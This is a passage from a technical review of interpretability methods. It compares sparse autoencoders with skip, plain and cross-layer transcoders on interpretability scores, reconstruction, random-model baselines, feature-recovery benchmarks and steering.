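| | | Plain transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | SAE | 71.8% | 67.2% | 0.30 | 0.79% |
| | | Plain transcoder | 83.7% | 77.5% | – | 1.46% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 86.9% | 81.1% | 0.42 | 0.59% |
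| Pythia-410M | 32 | SAE | 78.4% | 72.7% | 0.35 | 0.49% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 89.5% | 83.8% | 0.51 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 0.34 | 1.50% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 0.44 | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.53% |

The dictionaries have 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, 65,536 for Pythia-410M and 131,072 for the two larger models. In every pair, the skip transcoder scores higher than the SAE on all three tests and raises the loss less.

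The advantage of transcoders extends to weaker activations. As activations got weaker, the explanations of transcoder latents lost accuracy more slowly than those of SAE latents, and they also led to fewer false alarms. The scores of individual latents varied less in transcoders than in SAEs.

### Matching the designs on Pythia-160M

Pythia-160M is the only model in the table with two sparsity levels for each design. If we average fuzzing and detection, as Paulo and colleagues do for their plot, the points are:

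| | Loss increase, k = 32 | Score, k = 32 | Loss increase, k = 64 | Score, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.10% | 72.4% | 0.79% | 69.5% |
| Plain transcoder | 1.23% | 82.1% | 1.46% | 80.6% |
| Skip transcoder | 0.73% | 83.7% | 0.59% | 84.0% |

The skip transcoder with 32 active latents scores about 14 points higher than the SAE with 64, and it increases the loss slightly less. We can't interpolate to compare the two types at the same loss increase, because even the worse skip transcoder increases the loss less than the better SAE. But an SAE that matched the skip transcoder's loss increase would need more than 64 active latents, and its score would probably be below 69.5%.

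The plain transcoders are harder to compare with the SAEs because both raise the loss more than either SAE does. To compare them at equal loss, we have to extrapolate from the SAEs' scores. Between the two SAEs, the score rises by 2.9 points as the loss increase goes from 0.79% to 1.10%. At that rate, an SAE with a loss increase of 1.23% would score 73.6%, about 8 points below the plain transcoder with 32 active latents. To close that gap, the SAE's score would have to rise about eight times as steeply over the extra 0.13 percentage points. That seems unlikely, so the plain transcoder probably has more interpretable latents at that loss increase. But neither plain transcoder in these rows would suit a researcher who needs a loss increase of 1.1% or less.

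The plain transcoder's loss increase also goes up when k doubles, which is odd because a dictionary with more active latents should reconstruct better. Training may have gone badly at k = 64, or results may vary considerably between runs. An error of this size would not erase the skip transcoder's lead over the SAE. At the slope between the two SAEs, misjudging the loss increase by 0.25 percentage points would shift the SAE's expected score by only about 2 points.

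The paper's plot extends the comparison to dictionaries with 65,536 and 131,072 latents and, for most widths, to k = 128. Its caption claims an improvement on both axes only for skip transcoders. For plain transcoders, the text says they "generally" have higher interpretability scores at the same reconstruction loss. This matches the table, where the skip transcoder's advantage is clear but the plain transcoder's depends on extrapolation. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) interprets the result the same way and mainly uses skip transcoders, because plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs.

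These results differ from those of Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), whose plain transcoders damaged the model's predictions no more than SAEs did at the same L0. The studies used different sparsity rules, model layers and tuning. If the learning rate in the 2024 study favored either design, it favored transcoders.

### What the linear path contributes

Most of the skip transcoder's gain in interpretability over the SAE comes from predicting the MLP's output from its input, which the plain transcoder also does. With 32 active latents (k = 32), the plain transcoder scores 9.7 points above the SAE, and adding the linear path raises the lead to 11.3. At k = 64, the plain transcoder leads by 11.1 points and the skip transcoder by 14.5. The linear path accounts for the gain in reconstruction. It lowers the loss increase from 1.23% to 0.73% at k = 32, and from 1.46% to 0.59% at k = 64.

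A skip transcoder's linear path improves its reconstruction score, but nobody scores that path for interpretability. In a hypothetical case, a skip transcoder explains 87% of the variance in an MLP's output, and its linear path would explain 60% by itself. Even if all its latents had excellent explanations, those explanations would describe only the last 27 percentage points. An SAE that explains 80% does so entirely with latents that count towards its interpretability score.

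Results for individual layers of Pythia-160M give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Here is the variance explained by each design:

| Layer | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| 4 | 75.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 81.0% | 77.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 87.8% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 84.4% | 88.8% |

After layer 0, the linear path adds 4 to 13 points, and without it the transcoder explains slightly less than the SAE. These differences may understate the path's contribution because the path and the latents train together. The path can compute what some latents would compute in a plain transcoder, which frees those latents to represent something else.

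Paulo and colleagues see this division as a benefit. They believe that the linear path keeps the latents from redundantly representing a linear map, so they can represent important features instead. They also think the path is unlikely to hinder circuit tracing, because earlier work has shown how to include linear connections in the analysis. They leave interpreting the matrix, for example by breaking it into its main input and output directions, and comparing it with a direct linear approximation of the MLP to future work.

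That last comparison would also be fairer. Researchers could fit the best linear map from the MLP's input to its output, subtract its prediction from the output, and train an SAE on the remainder. Adding the linear prediction back would give the SAE a dense path of the same size as the skip transcoder's. If the skip transcoder still did better, the advantage would have to come from its latents. A simpler check is to report how much variance W_skip explains with every latent set to zero.

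### Which SAEs the transcoders beat

The paper's title is broader than its experiments. Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders only with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, so their recommendation to switch applies to those SAEs. Many researchers train SAEs on the residual stream, where transcoders have no direct counterpart because a transcoder is trained to imitate a component.

They respond that a skip transcoder can easily be converted to predict the residual stream after the MLP, by adding the identity matrix to W_skip so that the output includes the MLP's input. They also cite evidence that SAEs on neighboring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, while SAEs on neighboring MLPs learn different ones. For this reason, they think someone who plans to train several dictionaries would waste less compute by training transcoders.

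The conversion works, but the resulting increase in explained variance shouldn't count as better reconstruction. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 5, a transcoder that explains 90% of the MLP's output would explain about 99.5% of the residual stream after the conversion, because the identity matrix copies everything earlier layers put there. The transcoder's latents explain none of this copied content, which a residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct with its own latents.

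The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B may have trained badly. At the four layers that Paulo and colleagues list, they explain only 17 to 22% of the variance, compared with 58 to 93% for the SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. The skip transcoders on Gemma explain 67 to 82%. If the SAEs did train badly, the comparison on Gemma reflects the training more than the designs. Gemma also has the smallest gap in interpretability, about 4 points. A better SAE would explain more of the variance, but we can't tell whether its interpretability score would rise or fall.

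### Is the gap larger than the noise?

For most of the models, the difference in detection scores between transcoders and sparse autoencoders is larger than the likely measurement error. By the earlier estimate from van der Ben and colleagues' data, the margin of error on the difference between two dictionaries is about 1.1 points with 500 latents from each. The detection gaps are 11 and 14 points on Pythia-160M, 11 on Pythia-410M, 8 on Llama and 4 on Gemma. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, switching to another corpus moved the average detection score by up to 3.3 points, which is almost the whole Gemma gap. However, Paulo and colleagues scored both designs on the same text, which should remove much of that error.

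The gap also doesn't depend on the position clues that Chen found in fuzzing. Detection gives the scorer no marks, and its gaps are almost as large as those in fuzzing. But both tests used the same explainer and scorer, so they could share a bias towards patterns that are easy for one language model to describe. Scoring the dictionaries again with a different model would test this. The paper also gives only one result for each setting, so it doesn't show how much retraining the dictionaries would change the scores.

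How often latents are active could explain part of the interpretability gap. The average frequency is the same at equal k and width, but Paulo and colleagues report that transcoders had fewer high-frequency latents and more low-frequency ones, which are usually easier to describe. They don't consider this difference in frequency significant. Comparing latents in the same frequency range would show how much of the gap remains.

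The designs are closer on other tests. Averaged over the listed layers, absorption was 32% for SAEs and 41% for skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, 45% and 46% on Llama, and 30% and 31% on Gemma. Individual layers vary so widely that even the Pythia difference is weak evidence. On Llama, for example, the SAE had 81% absorption at layer 0 and 0.1% at layer 14, while the skip transcoder had 5% and 52%. Paulo and colleagues did not expect transcoders to reduce absorption, since they change the training target but learn latents in the same way. They suggest that Matryoshka training could reduce absorption in both designs.

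Transcoders and SAEs also had similar results on sparse probing. Paulo and colleagues found this surprising, since transcoders aren't trained to preserve all the information in an activation. They could not adapt SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept removal to transcoders, because those tests need latents that contain everything in the residual stream at a given position. Transcoders therefore have no results on some of the tests where SAE designs differ most.

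### A test with known neurons

We can't tell from an interpretability score whether the latents match the units the model computes with. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this by building a language model whose units are known. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on for each token, so its output is a sum of at most eight known vectors.

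These neurons are fairly easy to interpret. In a test similar to detection, 100 random neurons averaged 87%, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The researchers could therefore treat the more interpretable neurons as the correct answer and test which dictionary recovers them.

They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8, to match the MLP. For each neuron, they took the highest cosine similarity between its output vector and any latent direction, then averaged these values over all the neurons.

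The average was 0.71 for the transcoder's decoder and 0.47 for the SAE's. 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would give about 0.24. The transcoder also reconstructed better, with a normalized error of 0.010 against the SAE's 0.038. It still did better at k = 4 and k = 16, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, each trained from three random starts.

The SAE does worse, even though it receives the vector it has to reproduce, because it has to identify the active neurons from a sum of up to eight overlapping vectors. O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder with one linear step can't always do this. The transcoder receives the MLP's input instead. The MLP selects its active neurons from that input with one linear step, so the transcoder only has to learn the same step.

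This also makes the test unusually favorable to transcoders. A TopK transcoder of this size has almost exactly the same form as the MLP it imitates, so in principle it could reproduce the MLP perfectly. The MLPs of ordinary language models are dense, and on Pythia-160M the plain transcoder explained slightly less variance than the SAE at most layers. Korznikov and colleagues compared reconstruction and neuron recovery, and their interpretability scores are for the model's neurons, so the experiment supports the general case for transcoders but doesn't add a point to the plot. Even in these conditions, the average similarity was 0.71, so many latents differ noticeably from their closest neurons.

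### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A concept often persists through many layers of a model. If each layer has its own dictionary, each dictionary may have a separate latent for that concept. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which reads activations from several layers and reconstructs all of them from a single set of latents. They presented the work as preliminary.

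To compare a crosscoder with SAEs at equal reconstruction, researchers need one SAE for each layer the crosscoder covers and a single error measure across those layers. Activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth, so a plain sum of squared errors would mostly reflect the last layers. Dividing each layer's error by the variance of its activations avoids this. To measure the loss increase, researchers must also choose whether to replace the layers one at a time or all at once, because replacing several together raises the loss more than replacing one.

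The cross-layer transcoder applies the idea to MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe one in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer ℓ and can add to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The activations **a** and the reconstruction are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

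The reconstruction of the tenth MLP's output can use latents that read from any of the first ten layers. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all the MLPs, plus a sparsity penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the research model, they compared the cross-layer transcoders with ordinary per-layer transcoders and with the model's own neurons after setting weak activations to zero. They did not include SAEs in the comparison.

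Ameisen and colleagues used two interpretability scores, neither of which needs a written explanation:

- **Sort eval:** Claude sees the strongest examples for two random latents, then a new example that activates only one of them, and guesses which.
- **Contrastive eval:** Claude writes two prompts that differ in one important respect. It then sees the examples for a latent that is active on only one of the prompts, and guesses which prompt that was.

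Guessing gives 50% on both. An earlier update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports a plain average and a weighted average that counts examples with strong activations more. The weighted average favors latents that are clear when they activate most strongly. The sort eval has a weakness similar to that of detection with random excerpts. Two random latents out of 10 million are seldom related, so a judge with only a rough idea of each can usually tell them apart.

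The cross-layer transcoders did better than the per-layer ones on every measure of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons. In the research model, the researchers kept the sparsity penalty constant and varied the number of latents, and L0 stayed roughly the same. The points on these plots therefore differ in width and in training length, because wider dictionaries were trained for longer, whereas those of Paulo and colleagues also differ in sparsity.

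The largest cross-layer transcoder for the research model had a normalized error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88. When it replaced every MLP at once, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Replacing every MLP is a harder test than replacing one, because errors in one layer change the input to the next.

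Matching on the number of latents favors the cross-layer design, because each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer it can write to. The research model has 17 MLPs, so a latent has nine decoder directions on average. With the encoder direction, that makes ten vectors per latent instead of two, or five times as many parameters. When Ameisen and colleagues matched the designs on training compute instead, the cross-layer transcoders were better on some measures and about equal on others.

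The advantage in interpretability might also depend on which layers the latents read from. Early-layer latents mostly respond to particular tokens and phrases, which are easy to recognize. In one example, per-layer transcoders had a chain of Copenhagen latents across many layers, and the cross-layer transcoder replaced it with latents that read from layer 1. If this happens often, the cross-layer transcoder could score higher because more of its latents read from early layers. Comparing scores layer by layer would show whether this explains the advantage.

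### Counting L0 across layers

When a latent writes to several layers, there is more than one way to count how many are active. Suppose a model has 17 MLPs, and five latents that read from each layer are active on a token:

| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents, all layers | 85 | 85 |
| Decoder directions in use, all layers | 85 | 765 |
| Average per MLP output | 5 | 45 |

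Ameisen and colleagues count each active latent once, however many layers it writes to. This makes sense for a researcher who has to read the latents, because a latent for Copenhagen needs only one explanation. Ayonrinde and colleagues' measure of description length also counts latents this way.

But the two columns look equally sparse by this count, even though the cross-layer transcoder has on average nine times as many vectors to build each output from, and can use all 85 at the last layer. Its reconstruction should be better for that reason alone, so a comparison at equal L0 is weaker evidence of the quality of its latents than it appears. A researcher explaining one MLP's output also has 45 contributions to consider on average, though many may be tiny, since some latents write mainly to one or a few layers.

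Reporting both counts would solve most of this problem. For the second count, researchers could leave out any contribution shorter than, say, 1% of the output it adds to. The count of active latents should also cover all layers in both designs. Comparing a cross-layer total of 85 with a per-layer 5 would make the cross-layer transcoder look 17 times as dense as the other design, even though both have the same number of active latents.

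The way of counting also matters during training, because the sparsity penalty rewards latents that write to many layers. For a latent with activation a, the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is proportional to

$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert\, a\big)$$

where **d** joins all of the latent's decoder directions into one long vector, and c is a constant. Suppose c and a are both 1, and that four layers each need a vector of length one. Four separate latents pay 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05. A single latent that writes to all four has a joined vector of length 2 and pays tanh(2) = 0.96.

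Merging is harmless if the four layers repeat the same thing, but it can remove a step from a computation. Suppose a model detects "Copenhagen" in one layer, uses this to activate "Denmark" in the next, and uses "Denmark" to predict a word. Two per-layer latents would show both steps. A cross-layer latent that reads "Copenhagen" can write both vectors, which gives the same reconstruction with one active latent but hides that the first step caused the second.

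*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggested very different circuits for the same behavior.

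Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They changed the activations of latents in their cross-layer transcoders and compared the effects with those in the original model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They consider the simpler circuits worth this risk. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Draye, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) also see shared latents as a remedy for graphs that are too large and redundant to interpret.

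Changing how the penalty measures the decoder may not be enough to remove the incentive. In a LessWrong comment, Hansen reports an attempt to add up the lengths of a latent's decoder directions instead of joining them into one vector. In cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, this barely changed how L0 varied between layers, and it made the penalty harder to tune. The tanh function may explain why the change had so little effect. In the four-layer example, the merged latent's penalty would now be tanh(4), or 0.999, still less than a third of the total penalty for four separate latents.

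## What a higher score at equal reconstruction shows

Suppose one design scores higher than another at every level of reconstruction. A researcher might conclude that its latents are easier to describe, that they are closer to the features the model itself uses, or that they are more useful for tasks such as steering the model's output. The interpretability score measures only how easy the latents are to describe, so the other two conclusions need separate evidence:

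| Claim about the latents | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Easy to describe | Interpretability scores, human ratings, intruder detection |
| Faithful to the model's computation | Recovery of known features, comparison with untrained models and partly random dictionaries, agreement between training runs |
| Useful | Steering, editing facts, removing or detecting a concept |

Reconstruction quality is only weak evidence of faithfulness. A dictionary can preserve the model's predictions with the wrong latents, because the predictions depend on the sum of the active latents, and different sets of latents can have the same sum.

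### Interpretability scores for untrained models

If interpretability scores reflect what a model has learned, SAEs trained on an untrained model should score much lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

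- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step 0:** the model with the random weights it had before training.
- **Re-randomized:** random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- **Re-randomized except embeddings:** the same, but the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output keep their trained values.
- **Control:** the trained model, with a new random vector in place of each input token, so the same word never has the same vector twice.

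Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 latents from each SAE, mostly by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the scorer ranks a random correctly marked example above a random incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5.

On Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance showed a broadly similar pattern. An SAE for an untrained model can therefore appear close to one for a trained model on a plot of interpretability against explained variance. Plotting interpretability against loss increase would not allow this comparison, because an untrained model predicts badly with or without the SAE.

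The result depends on model size. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. The gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues made each SAE 64 times as wide as the model's activations, so the SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each token could therefore have its own latent. But width can't be the whole explanation, because much smaller SAEs on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as dimensions and k = 4, had similar interpretability scores, though their explained variance was clearly lower.

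The control also helps rule out the clues that Chen found in fuzzing as an explanation, because they should have helped the scorer on the control too. Detection, which avoids those clues, also gave similar results for the trained and randomized models.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the kinds of latents the SAEs learned. For each latent, they calculated the share of its activation that fell on each token in the vocabulary, using its strongest examples, and then the entropy of those shares:

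$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the randomized models.

For example, one latent from layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B is most active on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, training equipment or shoes. This latent is easy to describe, but it shows only that the token is still distinguishable from others in the network's activations. Among the randomized models' latents, those that responded to more varied tokens usually had lower scores. In the trained model, some latents responded to many different tokens and still scored well, but an average over latents does not show this difference.

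### Structure in the text and structure in the model

One reply to this result is that the SAEs may be describing the untrained models correctly. Heap and colleagues make this point themselves. A random network still performs a simple computation, which is to pass on structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input **x** is a sum of a few feature directions, so that **x** = D**z**, where **z** is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

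$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of **z** are active. If an SAE could recover those entries from **x**, it may also be able to recover them from W**x**, even though W is not learned.

Random networks may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network and found that, at the same explained variance, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with sparser activations than the original vectors required. They did not determine whether structure preserved from the input or structure added by the network matters more in language models.

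A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers thought the result was valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

This reply supports the first claim in the table but weakens the second. The latents may describe real patterns in the text and be easy to understand, but the same could be true of some latents in a trained model. A pattern can be present in an activation simply because it was in the input, and the interpretability score would be the same whether or not any later layer used it.

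SAEs seem to find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their entropy results suggest this difference, as do the SAEBench tests on which the trained version of Pythia-1B did better than the random one.

The most informative baseline for comparing two designs would be the gap between them on an untrained model. Suppose transcoders score 10 points higher than SAEs on a trained MLP. If the gap is the same on an untrained MLP, the advantage probably comes from how the dictionaries divide up their inputs. If the gap disappears there, the advantage depends on something the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested only SAEs, so we can't tell from their results which would happen.

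### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change. The decoder and the thresholds for activation learn.
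- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues took 200 random latents from each SAE with an L0 of 160. GPT-4o mini described each latent from its strongest examples, then judged 50 passages that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not.

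The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 on this test, and the soft-frozen one averaged 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). These are the results on the other tests, using the best kind of random starting direction for each baseline:

| BatchTopK SAE, L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
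| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE would look close to the fully trained one on a plot of interpretability against explained variance, but it leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained instead of 14.8%, which is 45% more error. A fully trained SAE could match that error with fewer active latents, and sparser SAEs usually have higher interpretability scores. The interpretability gap at equal reconstruction is therefore probably larger than the 2 to 3 points at equal L0. Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability at only one L0, so their results don't give a frontier.

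Even so, SAE designs often differ by no more than about 3 points, which is roughly what an SAE gains when its decoder directions can move freely instead of staying near random ones. With 200 latents per SAE and the spread in van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points. The interpretability result also comes from a single training run.

No single baseline matches fully trained SAEs on every test, although the paper's summary describes the baselines as matching them. The summary's probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and its editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs from three random starts on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baseline in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly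 better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The editing test may also be too insensitive to distinguish the dictionaries at some sites. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on probing, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar scores on such a test are weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

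### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

An obvious objection is that the soft-frozen decoder isn't really random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37°, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions in that space, the one closest to any given feature typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction 37° towards the feature raises the similarity to

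$$0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.09^2} \approx 0.67$$

For comparison, the fully trained SAE in the earlier test with known neurons averaged 0.47.

Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline with a different calculation. They show that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature's exact direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The bound is right for an exact match, but a latent that is only partly aligned with a feature can still help reconstruct it.

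They also tried stricter limits. The third column below applies the same calculation to each limit, and all the SAEs started from directions drawn evenly from the whole space:

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest turn | Highest similarity to a given feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.09 | 43.0% | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.40 | 69.1% | 0.637 | 0.681 |
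| 0.90 | 26° | 0.52 | 73.4% | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.67 | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | Any | 1 | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Allowing decoder directions to turn by up to 18° closes more than 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen decoder and the fully trained one, so random directions alone don't account for the soft-frozen SAE's good reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues interpret this as "lazy training", in which an SAE reduces its error through many small adjustments without finding new directions. In one of their ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder directions had moved little, and ended at 0.86.

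The fully frozen baselines avoid the objection, but they do much worse on reconstruction. Even the frozen decoder's 57.0% depends on some information from the model, since its random directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, it explains 43.0%. Neither frozen baseline would be near the fully trained SAE on the plot.

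The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for interpretability because detection-style tests depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines still train the encoder. When the encoder directions were random, only about 30% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents scored above 0.7, while the average for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. The interpretability score therefore depends on what the encoder learns, but it barely tests the decoder, which determines what each latent adds to the reconstruction.

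The editing test has a related weakness. It trains a mask that selects which latents to swap between two tokens, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". With tens of thousands of latents, the mask may select a combination that changes the right fact even if no single latent represents it. The soft-frozen SAE's high score shows that its latents are useful together, but each one may still be a poor match for the model's own features.

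Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and comparing them on each test separately. They say the same method would work for transcoders, but they have not tried it.

### Recovering known features

The most direct test of faithfulness uses artificial activations made from known features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by summing about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was more than 0.8.

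In one version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK recovered three), while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Dictionaries with the same explained variance, width and target L0 can therefore differ by a factor of five in how many features they recover.

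The percentages are low partly because the test counts rare and common features equally, and the SAEs mostly recovered the most common ones. Based on the frequency distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If TopK recovered exactly that 43%, it would miss more than half of the features but just over 1% of the activations. For someone looking for a rare feature, such as one involved in an unusual kind of harmful behavior, the share of features recovered matters more than the share of activations.

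These artificial features also occur independently, unlike those in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which features are correlated. Here recovery is the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any latent, averaged over features:

| Design | k | Explained variance | Average recovery |
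|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 89.7% | 0.644 |
| TopK | 100 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 79.9% | 0.322 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 84.4% | 0.441 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 77.3% | 0.309 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

Matching these dictionaries on reconstruction does not make them equally faithful. Three of them explain 89 to 90% of the variance, but their average recovery is 0.64 for TopK with k = 20, 0.49 for BatchTopK with k = 100 and 0.50 for JumpReLU with k = 100.

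However, in 27 of the 28 possible pairs of dictionaries in the table, the dictionary with higher explained variance also has higher recovery. Explained variance is therefore informative on this benchmark, although a high value doesn't guarantee good recovery. This is only one artificial dataset, and the order can reverse. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier example, a wrong dictionary reconstructed better than the correct one at a low L0.

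It is unclear whether TopK's advantage carries over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues doubt it, because partly random TopK SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma. But they argue that the Gemma tests can't confirm that an SAE has recovered the model's features, and those tests can't show that it has failed to, either. The artificial tests did not include interpretability scores, so we don't know whether a score like detection would have been higher for the dictionaries with better recovery.

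Comparing separate training runs gives some evidence about faithfulness even when the true features are unknown. If the model has one correct set of feature directions, two SAEs that have both found it should have similar decoders. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) measures the similarity between decoders trained from different random starts and compares it with the similarity between random dictionaries. When training compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. At most one of two SAEs with such different decoders can have found the correct set. Similar decoders would not prove faithfulness, though, since two SAEs can make the same mistake.

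### Interpretability and steering

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are more useful for steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening a latent. They used 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering five designs, six levels of L0 and three language models. To steer with a latent, they added its decoder direction **d** to the residual stream:

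$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m\, \mathbf{d}$$

Here m is a scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength. A language model then rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any one of them makes the score 0. For example, an output rated 1 for expressing the concept, 2 for following the instruction, and 2 for fluency scores 1.5.

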